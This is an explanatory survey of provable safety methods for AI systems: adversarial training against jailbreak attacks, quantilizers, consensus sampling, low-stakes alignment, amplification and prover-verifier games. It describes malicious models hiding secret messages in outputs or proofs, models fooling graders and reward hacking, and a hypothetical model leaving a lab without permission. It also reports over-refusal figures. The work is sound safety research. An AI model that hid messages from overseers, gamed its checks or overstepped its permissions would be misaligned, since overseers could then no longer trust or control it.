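| PAIR (readable prompts) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
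| GCG (unreadable strings; needs the weights) | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker (ten tries per request) | 55.6 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 9.7 |

The improvement is large, but smallest against GCG, the one attack here that does not produce readable text. On Qwen, the earlier method Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%. Training the attacker to attack better also helped. When Paulus and colleagues taught it only the correct output format, the success rate against Qwen on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, was 16.6% instead of 8.5%.

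Some of the added safety came from refusing too much. Llama's compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on another over-refusal test. Attack success rates of around 10% might be tolerable in a low-stakes setting, where developers can retrain a model before a few errors do much harm, but they are far too high for the settings Ziegler and colleagues had in mind.

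The results also depended on how the judge evaluated answers. When it scored each answer separately instead of comparing two directly, rewards during training looked better, but the success rate of a standard set of precomputed attacks against Qwen rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier for the models to exploit.

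## Bounds that hold for every possible harm

Adversarial training needs a judge that recognises bad behaviour, and the security game of Villa and colleagues needs a predicate φ that defines it. Two constructions need neither, because their bound holds for every definition of harm, even one that an adversary picks after studying the system. The bound is only relative, though, and limits the system's harm to some multiple of the harm that a trusted source of outputs would do.

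Both constructions use the same piece of algebra. Let P be the system's probability distribution over outputs and Q the trusted one, and suppose that P(y) ≤ R × Q(y) for every output y. Then for any harm function c that is never negative,

Σ P(y) c(y) ≤ R × Σ Q(y) c(y).

The system's expected harm is at most R times the trusted source's. If c is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the same inequality limits the probability of catastrophe. The proof needs no hardness assumption, so the bound holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power, as with the one-time pad.

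### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to systems that maximise a utility function. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its utility function ignores market crashes, the most profitable strategy might cause one.

A quantilizer needs a utility function U, which may be wrong, a number q between 0 and 1, and a *base distribution* γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It works in three steps:

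1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions, down to the point where their combined probability under γ is q.
3. Choose among these at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 1 this simply imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes maximisation over the actions that γ allows.

The actions left after step 2 have a combined probability of q under γ, so step 3 divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. Every other action gets probability 0. Each action a therefore has probability at most γ(a)/q, and by the inequality above, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of γ.

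Suppose one in a million of the strategies a human trader might choose would cause a crash costing $1 billion. Imitating the trader then has an expected cost of $1,000 per decision, while a maximiser might cause the crash every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses from the top 1% of strategies by profit. At worst, that 1% includes all the crash-causing strategies, which make up 1 in 10,000 of it, so the expected cost is at most $100,000 per decision.

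Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher expected utility with the same guarantee. If a rule chooses some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, the adversary can put all the harm on that action and break the bound. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

### How safe the base distribution has to be

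The guarantee assumes that actions drawn from γ are rarely harmful. If one human action in a thousand is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause a disaster 10% of the time. If one in a hundred is, it could cause a disaster every time. These worst cases require the disastrous actions to rank near the top by utility, but that is the situation quantilizers are meant for.

Developers can partly check the assumption by observing the base distribution. To keep the quantilizer's disaster rate below one in a million with q = 0.01, they need a base rate below one in 100 million. Confirming that rate by the 3/n rule takes 300 million recorded actions without a disaster. If γ is a model trained to imitate people, they must also show that it takes dangerous actions no more often than people do.

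Another weakness is that the bound counts only harms. Ordinary actions may have large side effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if an action can be better than U indicates by up to b, the guaranteed performance falls by b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b when q = 0.01. If there is no limit on these hidden benefits, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

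The bound also compounds when a system quantilizes each step of a task separately. Each step can multiply a probability by 1/q, so n steps can multiply the probability of a whole plan by (1/q)^n. If a person would take each step of a ten-step harmful plan 1% of the time, independently, they would complete the plan with probability 10^−20. But a 0.01-quantilizer completes it with certainty if the harmful action has the highest utility at every step.

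Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans would keep the probability at or below 10^−18, but the system would have to compare whole plans, and it could improve on the human by much less. The compounding matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If the harms of separate steps add up, the factor stays at 1/q for any number of steps.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a flawed reward. In a pinball game, the score rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers forever, which the designer did not want. To build the quantilizers, Carey trained neural networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. In all three games, the quantilizers did better by the true standard than systems trained to maximise the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in a game about a hopping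 robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theorem applied.

A quantilizer's usefulness is limited because it can't act very differently from γ. If a person would think of a certain cancer treatment once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer proposes it at most once in ten million. Making q small enough to find the treatment reliably would raise the permitted harm to about a billion times γ's expected harm.

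Developers already use a similar method, best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It can return only an answer that the model draws, so any answer is at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same factor of 100. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, because an atypical answer can then score high without being good. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers that look atypical. Drawing samples becomes too slow when q is very small, and one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

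### Two models, one of them clean

A quantilizer needs one distribution that developers trust, but sometimes they have several models and know only that at least one is clean. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, solved a version of this problem for copyright. They split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1.

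In one of their examples, two models each print a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draw from the same harmless outputs. Each model gives probability 0 to the text it never saw, so the combined model never prints either text. Rescaling doubles the probabilities of the harmless outputs, so every output is at most twice as likely as it would be from a model that had never seen the copyrighted work in question.

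In general, the factor is 1 divided by the *overlap* of the two models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. The assumption that one model is clean is unusually solid here because the developers split the data themselves, although they have to find duplicates of each work first. But nobody knows how to split training data so that one of the resulting models is sure to be aligned.

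### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to k models, some of which may be malicious. They are concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

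1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without an accepted output, the algorithm *abstains*, meaning that it returns nothing.

For every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning an output in that set is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of drawing y is its average probability over all k models, and multiplying by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s smallest of those k probabilities. That average can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. R rounds multiply the risk by at most R.

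Suppose three models can each write program A, B or X, and X contains a hidden vulnerability. Models 1 and 2 are safe, model 3 is malicious, and s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 39.9% | 59.9% | 10% | 36.6% | 25% | 68% |
| X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 30.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

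A model picked at random would return X 30% of the time. One round of consensus sampling returns some program 45% of the time and returns X 0.1% of the time. With five rounds, the algorithm returns X about 0.2% of the time, within the 0.5% bound, and abstains 5% of the time.

Abstention allows the safety bound to hold even when the models disagree completely. How often it happens depends on the overlap between safe models. With three models and s = 2, each round succeeds with probability at least half the overlap of the two safe ones. In the example the overlap is 0.8, so the chance of abstaining is at most 0.6^R. If the overlap were 0.2, the limit would be 0.9^R. Getting that below 5% would take 29 rounds, and the risk could then be 29 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

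They also tried the algorithm on an image generator. Two sources produced ordinary images, while a third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked normal. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends up to 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model sampled independently, so their output distributions overlapped completely, which would not be true of different models.

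### Finding safe models that agree

Consensus sampling requires enough safe models with overlapping outputs. Developers can estimate the overlap directly from the probabilities the models output, but they can't check safety this way. Assuming that two of three models are safe is weaker than assuming that a particular one is, but it is still an assumption about alignment.

The assumption that at least s of the k models are safe is most plausible when models fail independently. To get a backdoor past the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But a single jailbreak often works on many models, so Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks. Correlated errors also complicate the evidence for debate, and they could defeat this method entirely if every model learned the same bad aim. Training the models differently makes shared faults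 less likely, but it also tends to reduce the overlap between their outputs.

Low overlap is the main practical obstacle for language models. If one model always writes "colour" and another always writes "color", their overlap is zero on any text containing the word, even if they agree about everything else. Smaller differences accumulate over a long answer, so the method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short answers. Kalai and colleagues note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the text while larger models supply brief hints. Either way, users lose any exceptional answer that only one model can produce, because the algorithm can't distinguish it from a sabotaged answer that only one model produces.

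The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. With R = 4, a malicious model can leak at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per response. The hidden card number in the image test took 67 bits, so after 29 responses the bound no longer rules out a complete leak. The copyright version has a similar gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can meet the definition of Vyas and colleagues and still enable verbatim copying, for example by a user who sends many prompts.

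*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses one safe model instead of several clean ones. The safe model is trained only on permissively licensed text and restrains a more capable model. The method limits how far the distribution of whole answers can diverge from the safe model's, but its main measure of divergence is an average, so a few outputs could still become much more likely than under the safe model. For copyright, developers can make the safe model safe by choosing its training data, but alignment has no equivalent of a licence to show which data is safe.

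*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), another follow-up, tries to eliminate abstention. In its simulations, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time when a minority of models were unsafe, and 83% when the unsafe models colluded. The paper's alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always answers, returning one of the rejected candidates if it accepts none in R rounds. Its "safe rate", the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, was 83%, compared with 20% for ordinary consensus sampling.

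This comparison counts every abstention as a failure. Responses from unsafe models were more common with the new method, at 17% of runs against 8%, and at 32% against 16% under collusion. A response from an unsafe model can still be harmless, so these figures don't measure the risk that the theorems limit. The new method's bound also has an extra term, the probability that all R rounds fail multiplied by the risk of the fallback answer. The paper treats this term as negligible, but if each round has a one-in-a-million chance of success, all of a hundred rounds will almost always fail, and the fallback answer has no useful guarantee.

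## Splitting alignment into named subproblems

Most of the constructions so far depend on something that nobody yet knows how to supply, such as a standard of harm, a reliable overseer or a set of safe models. Some researchers start by naming the missing pieces as problems A, B and C, then argue that solving all of them would make a system safe in a context D. The proposed safety case for debate has this form, with D limited to deployments in which a few mistakes do little harm.

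The argument resembles the cipher's reduction. An attacker who broke the cipher would also break the generator, and a system that did harm in D would show that at least one of A, B and C was unsolved. But the cipher's reduction is a proof about exactly defined objects, while the step from A, B and C to safety is usually an informal argument. A split can also be valid but useless if one of the parts is as hard as the whole problem.

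### Low stakes and catastrophes

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) divides the problem by how much damage a single decision can do. A setting is low-stakes if we care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes settings where an AI system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Serious harm is still possible in a low-stakes setting. Christiano points out that even if safeguards made every big change slow, things could get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

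In the formal version, the system makes T decisions, one after another. The definition uses three quantities:

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and acts as an aligned system would from then on.
- ρ is an upper limit on how much the choice of a single output can change U_t.
- k is the training delay. The model that acts at step t + k has learned from all the data up to step t.

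The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), where the O allows for a constant factor.

Suppose that factor is 1 and a company's purchasing assistant makes a million decisions, each costing at most $10, with a training delay of 100 decisions. The shortfall is then at most 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision, so the bound per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. But if a single decision could destroy the company, worth $1 billion, the bound after a million decisions is $100 trillion, which guarantees nothing because the company has only $1 billion to lose.

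Christiano argues for the bound, in the case k = 1, by adding up the loss at each step. Suppose two aligned decisions would be worth 10 in total. The system's first output is poor, so the total would be 8 even if the second decision were aligned. The second output is also poor, and the final total is 5. The shortfall of 5 is the 2 lost at the first step plus the 3 lost at the second. In general, the shortfall is the sum over all steps of U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output). Online learning theorists call a sum like this *regret* and have proved theorems that bound it.

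One of these theorems covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is a global one) and the aligned model stays fixed, regret grows no faster than √T. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so nobody has proved the bound for real models. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, at least when regret is measured against the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

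If he is right, the main remaining problem in the low-stakes setting is the training signal. Ideally it would be an unbiased estimate of U_t, but nobody can compute the utility of a decision whose effects appear years later. Christiano therefore settles for a system that, given the available information, can be expected to do as well as an aligned one.

The signal also has to stay accurate on whatever outputs the system learns to produce. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a learned reward model with sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error level, some data distributions still allow high regret. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the system away from the data used to test the reward model. Retraining on the new outputs can correct this, but only if someone can judge them. Christiano expects a good signal to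 require "knowing what the model knows", a problem now called eliciting latent knowledge.

The other subproblem is reliability when a single error could be catastrophic. Good average performance is not enough, and developers cannot wait for a failure and then retrain. Ziegler and colleagues attempted this subproblem with their injury classifier. In 2021 Christiano started with the low-stakes problem partly because he could define it but did not quite know how to formulate the catastrophic one.

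### Are the parts easier than the whole?

An older approach divides alignment into *outer alignment*, finding a training objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment*, producing a model that pursues that objective. Turner (2022) argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that each part may be harder than alignment itself.

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the model successfully adopts the objective of maximizing this estimate, its goal is a high estimate rather than diamonds. It will therefore search for plans that fool the grader, and the developers will need a grader that a superintelligence cannot fool. Turner would rather train the model to have diamonds as its goal. On this view, the loss function is a tool for shaping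 the model's goals and doesn't have to match them.

In comments on a draft, Christiano replied that the reward only has to correlate with utility in the situations the model can reach, closely enough that the model can't predict where the two differ. Another reader objected that if loss functions only chisel the model, developers have less control over the result, so alignment looks harder rather than easier.

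Part of Turner's criticism does not apply to the low-stakes split, because the regret bound limits what the system does without requiring it to care about anything in particular. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly because "outer alignment" was too vague to test proposals against, and he thought that assuming models try to minimise their loss would lead to a dead end. Turner's criticism of graders does apply, because the training signal has to stay accurate on outputs that a capable system has found by optimising against it.

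Turner also discusses Daniel Ziegler's version of the split, which asks for two guarantees. Overseers must be able to grade every training situation that the model can understand, and the model must avoid catastrophic decisions in every possible deployment situation. Turner considers both too demanding, since probably no human has ever behaved adequately in every possible situation. Trying to meet the second could even do damage. For example, adversarial training might convince a well-meaning model that someone is dying outside the lab. If the model leaves the lab without permission in order to help, and the developers penalise it, they may teach it to care less about people.

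A reduction claims only that solving the parts would be enough, so it isn't refuted if another route to alignment exists. But the parts do have to be easier than the whole. Turner argues that they are not, citing researchers' failure to write a safe objective even for tasks that sound simple, such as duplicating one strawberry. This failure shows that grading is hard, but not that it is harder than shaping a model's values directly, which nobody knows how to do reliably either.

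### Amplifying capability, reliability and security

Christiano's 2016 plan splits the work differently. *Capability amplification* combines many fast, weak agents into a slower, stronger one, for example by letting a person delegate parts of a question to copies of a model. *Reliability amplification* makes failures rarer in an agent that usually behaves well. *Security amplification* makes it harder to find inputs on which the agent behaves badly. Developers would train a new, fast model to imitate the slower combined agent, then repeat the process with the new model.

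Reliability needs separate work because combining agents multiplies their errors. If each agent fails 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result, a group of ten fails about 10% of the time. A model trained to imitate that group fails just as often, and a group of ten such models fails about 63% of the time.

Christiano's remedy is to have three agents vote. They discuss a question, each proposes an action, and each approves the proposals it finds acceptable. The group then takes one of the proposals with the most approvals. If each agent is bad 1% of the time, independently, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time, and then the result depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.03% if they always can, but stays at 1% if they choose at random.

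Computers use similar voting to correct errors, but a calculation has one right answer. Voting may not help at all if a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents cannot agree on a good one. Consensus sampling has the same difficulty when safe models' outputs do not overlap. Voting also fails if the bad agent is much more capable than the others and can talk them into a subtle mistake.

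Voting doesn't help on an input that makes most copies of an agent fail. If each copy fails on it 90% of the time, a majority of three fails 97% of the time. Security amplification is meant to address this problem. *Universality and security amplification* defines it as combining cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them, where an attack is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Christiano's proposed method, *meta-execution*, never shows the whole input to any single agent. If a certain phrase would corrupt an agent, each agent might see only one word of it. Christiano later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own.

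Amplification is a much older idea in cryptography. If an attacker can solve a puzzle 90% of the time, a system that requires solutions to 100 independent puzzles should admit the attacker only about 0.003% of the time. Cryptographers have proved that repetition strengthens some weak schemes even if the attacker works on all the puzzles together, although not always by as much as multiplying the probabilities suggests.

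They have also studied how amplifying one property can weaken another. Suppose a channel loses 10% of messages and leaks 10% to an eavesdropper, independently. Sending three copies cuts the chance of losing the message to 0.1% but raises the chance of a leak to 27%. Splitting the message into three pieces, all of which are needed to read it, cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1% but raises the chance of loss to 27%. *Simultaneous Secrecy and Reliability Amplification for a General Channel Model* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method can improve both properties for the most general kind of channel, but that some method can for a restricted class, at least for some error rates.

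Christiano's plan involves a similar trade-off, since capability amplification makes agents less reliable and reliability amplification makes them less capable. Suppose a capability step adds 5 units of ability and makes errors ten times as common, while a reliability step removes 2 units and makes errors twenty times rarer. One of each leaves the system 3 units more capable with half the errors. But if a reliability step removed 6 units and only halved the errors, the system would lose about 20 units undoing the errors from one capability step, more than the 5 it gained, and the plan would fail. Nobody has a unit of ability that would let researchers check which case they are in.

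In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) considered this task less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, raised a more basic objection, that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. If each person in a large bureaucracy of good people worked for one day and carried out a few steps of a computation, together they might run an algorithm that none of them understood, and their good intentions would not influence its goals. Yudkowsky asked for a narrower assumption under which the whole would be aligned if its parts were.

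Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts is not automatically aligned. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so developers should start with agents that have no harmful optimisation inside them and combine these agents without introducing any. He conceded that if the combined agents carried out such optimisation anyway, the original problem would remain. He also expected imitation to be imperfect, and relied on two further techniques to catch the resulting problems: overseers who understand how a model chose its actions, and training against worst-case failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The plan therefore needs more than three parts. A central disagreement also remained over whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, which Christiano hoped experiments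 would settle.

### ARC's list as a dependency tree

Mike Winer's 2026 account of research at ARC lists five ingredients, one of them optional. The plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. The ingredients can be arranged by what depends on what:

- Goal: a model whose estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low
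  - An estimator that works from the network's weights
    - A method for randomly chosen networks
    - A way to detect the structure that training adds, and to turn it into advice for the estimator
  - A way to describe the inputs that the model will meet in the real world
  - Something to align to: a function that scores outputs or states of the world
  - Optional: mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the right reasons

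The method for random networks is the closest to mathematics. ARC's matching sampling principle is the claim that for every network architecture, some estimator based on the weights does at least as well as running the network on random inputs. ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling for one simple architecture. But Winer says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the property that separates the estimators it wants from disguised sampling.

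The advice for trained networks has no agreed mathematical form. Winer's best guess is that it will resemble a compressed description of the network, but ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example. The problem of real-world inputs is clearer. Once researchers specify a family of possible input distributions, it becomes a series of ordinary technical questions, most of which ARC has not yet attempted.

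Winer specifies only that the thing to align to must be a mathematically well-defined function, which may be too slow to use in practice. Nobody has a candidate, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is that the function must reward making the world better without rewarding an AI for persuading its user that the world is better. Nobody has turned the anomaly detection subproblem into a well-defined conjecture.

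Every branch except anomaly detection is necessary. Even the estimator needs the scoring function, because it can't estimate the probability of catastrophe without a rule for what counts as one. That rule is the predicate φ from the security game. The tree also covers both halves of the low-stakes split. Christiano began with the training signal because he could define that problem, but ARC now works mostly on catastrophes and has spent little time on what to reward.

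### Could a challenge refute the assumption?

Cryptographers have long worried about reductions that rest on doubtful assumptions. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor (2003) imagines Alice showing Bob a new signature scheme whose security depends on a new, complicated assumption. That assumption may be no weaker than the statement "this scheme is secure". Naor proposes judging an assumption by how easily someone could refute it if it were false, ideally by solving a published challenge.

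Suppose the assumption is that no attacker with a given amount of time succeeds with probability above ε. Naor distinguishes three classes:

- *Efficiently falsifiable*: the cost of making the challenge and checking a solution grows only with log(1/ε). Factoring belongs here, since anyone can check a solution by multiplying.
- *Falsifiable*: the cost may grow with 1/ε. The assumption about the generator G belongs here. A challenger publishes many pairs of strings, each with one random string and one from G, and asks which is which.
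- *Somewhat falsifiable*: the checker may have to run the attacker's own program, for instance because the attack involves a long series of questions and answers.

For an ε of one in a billion, log₂(1/ε) is about 30, while 1/ε is a billion.

Some assumptions fit none of these classes. One of Naor's examples is the assumption that for every program that produces certain pairs of numbers, another program produces the same pairs along with the secret exponent behind them. Refuting it would require showing that no such second program exists, and no simple challenge can do that.

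Naor's classes apply only to computational assumptions, but the same question is useful for alignment.

| Assumption | What would count against it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a neural network online has regret of about √T | A task on which regret grows much faster | Anyone who can repeat the training |
| The training signal tracks true utility | A harmful output with a high score | Only someone who can recognise the harm |
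| Some way of combining aligned agents preserves alignment | Repeated failures, though another method might still work | Nobody conclusively |
| A particular estimator matches sampling on random networks | Larger errors than sampling on a fresh set of networks | Anyone who can afford enough samples |
| Every surprising behaviour of a network has a structural explanation | A behaviour that nobody can explain | Nobody conclusively, since an explanation may turn up later |

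The estimator does best on this test. A challenger can publish random networks and compare the estimates with heavy sampling. The comparison requires much more sampling for catastrophes, because by the 3/n rule the number of samples needed to confirm a failure rate below ε grows with 1/ε.

Like Naor's unclassified example, the assumptions about combining agents and explaining behaviour each claim that something exists without saying how to find it. Researchers can make such claims testable by committing to a particular method. Winer does not commit to one, but says that continued failure to find good small examples of structure would be "a huge red flag".

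The training signal is a different case. Experimenters can easily set a challenge when they already know the answer, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers the overseers cannot check. A successful attack might go unnoticed on such questions.

An assumption that passes Naor's test may still be wrong, and this includes cryptographic assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But a published challenge gives people a reason to attack an assumption, which creates a record of failed attempts. Alignment assumptions mostly lack such a record, including the human judgment oracle on which debate depends. Naor's list of open problems includes finding falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do and developing systems with security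 proofs based on them.

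## Models that must prove their claims to a verifier

An overseer who cannot judge a model's answer can ask the model for an interactive proof that the answer is correct. The overseer needs a verifier that someone has proved sound, but no assumptions about the model's aims, training or past record, because soundness holds for every question and every prover.

### A proof with every answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a function F that gives the correct answer to each question, and a verifier V, an ordinary program that people wrote and analysed. The model, acting as the prover, answers a question, V may ask it follow-up questions, and V then accepts or rejects the answer. V must be complete and sound, where soundness means that V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question or the prover.

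A model is *β-self-proving* if V accepts its answer with probability at least β when the question is drawn from a given distribution. This probability is an average over questions, whereas s limits the probability that V accepts a wrong answer to any one question. A model with a low β is not very useful, because V rejects many of its answers, but the limit s still applies to its wrong answers.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the proof is a pair of integers, 1 and −1, that satisfy 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. V checks that the pair produces the claimed answer and that the answer divides both numbers.

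No wrong answer can pass both checks. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no pair produces it, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 53. The pair 2 and −2 produces 106, but 106 does not divide 159. So s is 0 here, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. V needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

There are two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, an honest prover supplies examples of accepted answers and proofs, and the model learns to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs and training reinforces the ones V accepts. The second method needs no honest prover, but the model must already produce some proofs that V accepts, because it learns nothing from rejected ones.

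Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

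The model often gave the right answer without a valid proof. After plain transcript learning, a user who accepted only proved answers would discard about 40% of the model's answers, nearly all of them correct. Training on examples that included steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the greatest common divisor, closed most of the gap between correct and proved answers. Reinforcement learning was much slower, taking more than a month on one graphics card.

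Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning produces a (1 − ε)-self-proving model from a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the maximum length of the prover's messages. The theorem assumes that the training objective is concave (so every local maximum is a global maximum), which is not generally true of neural networks. Soundness does not depend on this theorem, and if training goes badly, V rejects more answers.

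Soundness constrains the model's answer but not its choice of proof. The pairs (1, −1), (4, −5), (7, −9) and infinitely many others all prove that the answer is 53, so a hostile model could hide a message in which pair it sends. V would need an extra rule to prevent this, such as accepting only the smallest pair.

Developers now widely train language models with a variant of the second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward often comes from a checker that nobody has proved sound. For example, if the checker runs a finite set of test cases, a faulty program can pass them all.

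### Training the verifier too

If nobody can write V by hand, developers can try to train it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier's reward depends on answering correctly, while the prover's depends on getting the verifier to say yes, even when the correct answer is no. The two networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

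Whether the game leads to a sound protocol depends on the order of play:

- If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to check anything.
- If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, because the verifier could use any information against it.
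- If both choose at once and then see the question, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message.
- If the verifier commits first and the question comes later, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

The last order resembles cryptography, where the designer publishes the cipher before the attacker chooses a strategy.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could see only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly against it. The verifier was almost never fooled, whereas one trained with a fully cooperative prover was fooled every time. As with adversarial training, this test can miss a false proof that is hard to find.

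*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that equilibria can fail to correspond to sound protocols when the prover and verifier may use a wider range of strategies. The paper introduces a game that allows several rounds of messages and scores both players on the verifier's worst-case error. It proves that, if a valid proof system exists for a problem, the valid systems are exactly the game's approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

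This turns the search for a sound verifier into a search for an equilibrium, but does not show that training will find one. Developers also can't compute the worst-case error because, as in adversarial training, it is a maximum over all inputs.

Hammond and Adam-Day tried several such games on code. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its description, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. Half of the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. That figure is an average over test programs, and they did not train with the theory's recommended methods for worst-case error. They warn that the approach does not yet guarantee safety, and that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

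In a 2024 experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on the original prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool, although the main aim was to produce solutions that people could follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed model to find the answer and a separate model to turn it into a proof that the verifier can check.

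A learned verifier can have a guarantee under narrower conditions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that, with high probability, reject any faulty reasoning about problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. This guarantee covers an adversary who can choose the reasoning but not the problem.

### When the computation needs human answers

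Suppose a model drafts a contract, and checking it properly would take 10,000 human judgments. Classical interactive proofs require a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody can write for human judgment.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can work for all computations that use an oracle. For example, if a result depends on 10,000 oracle answers all being right, the verifier has to check every one. Debate adds a competing prover, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that debate also has a limit when human judgment is a black box.

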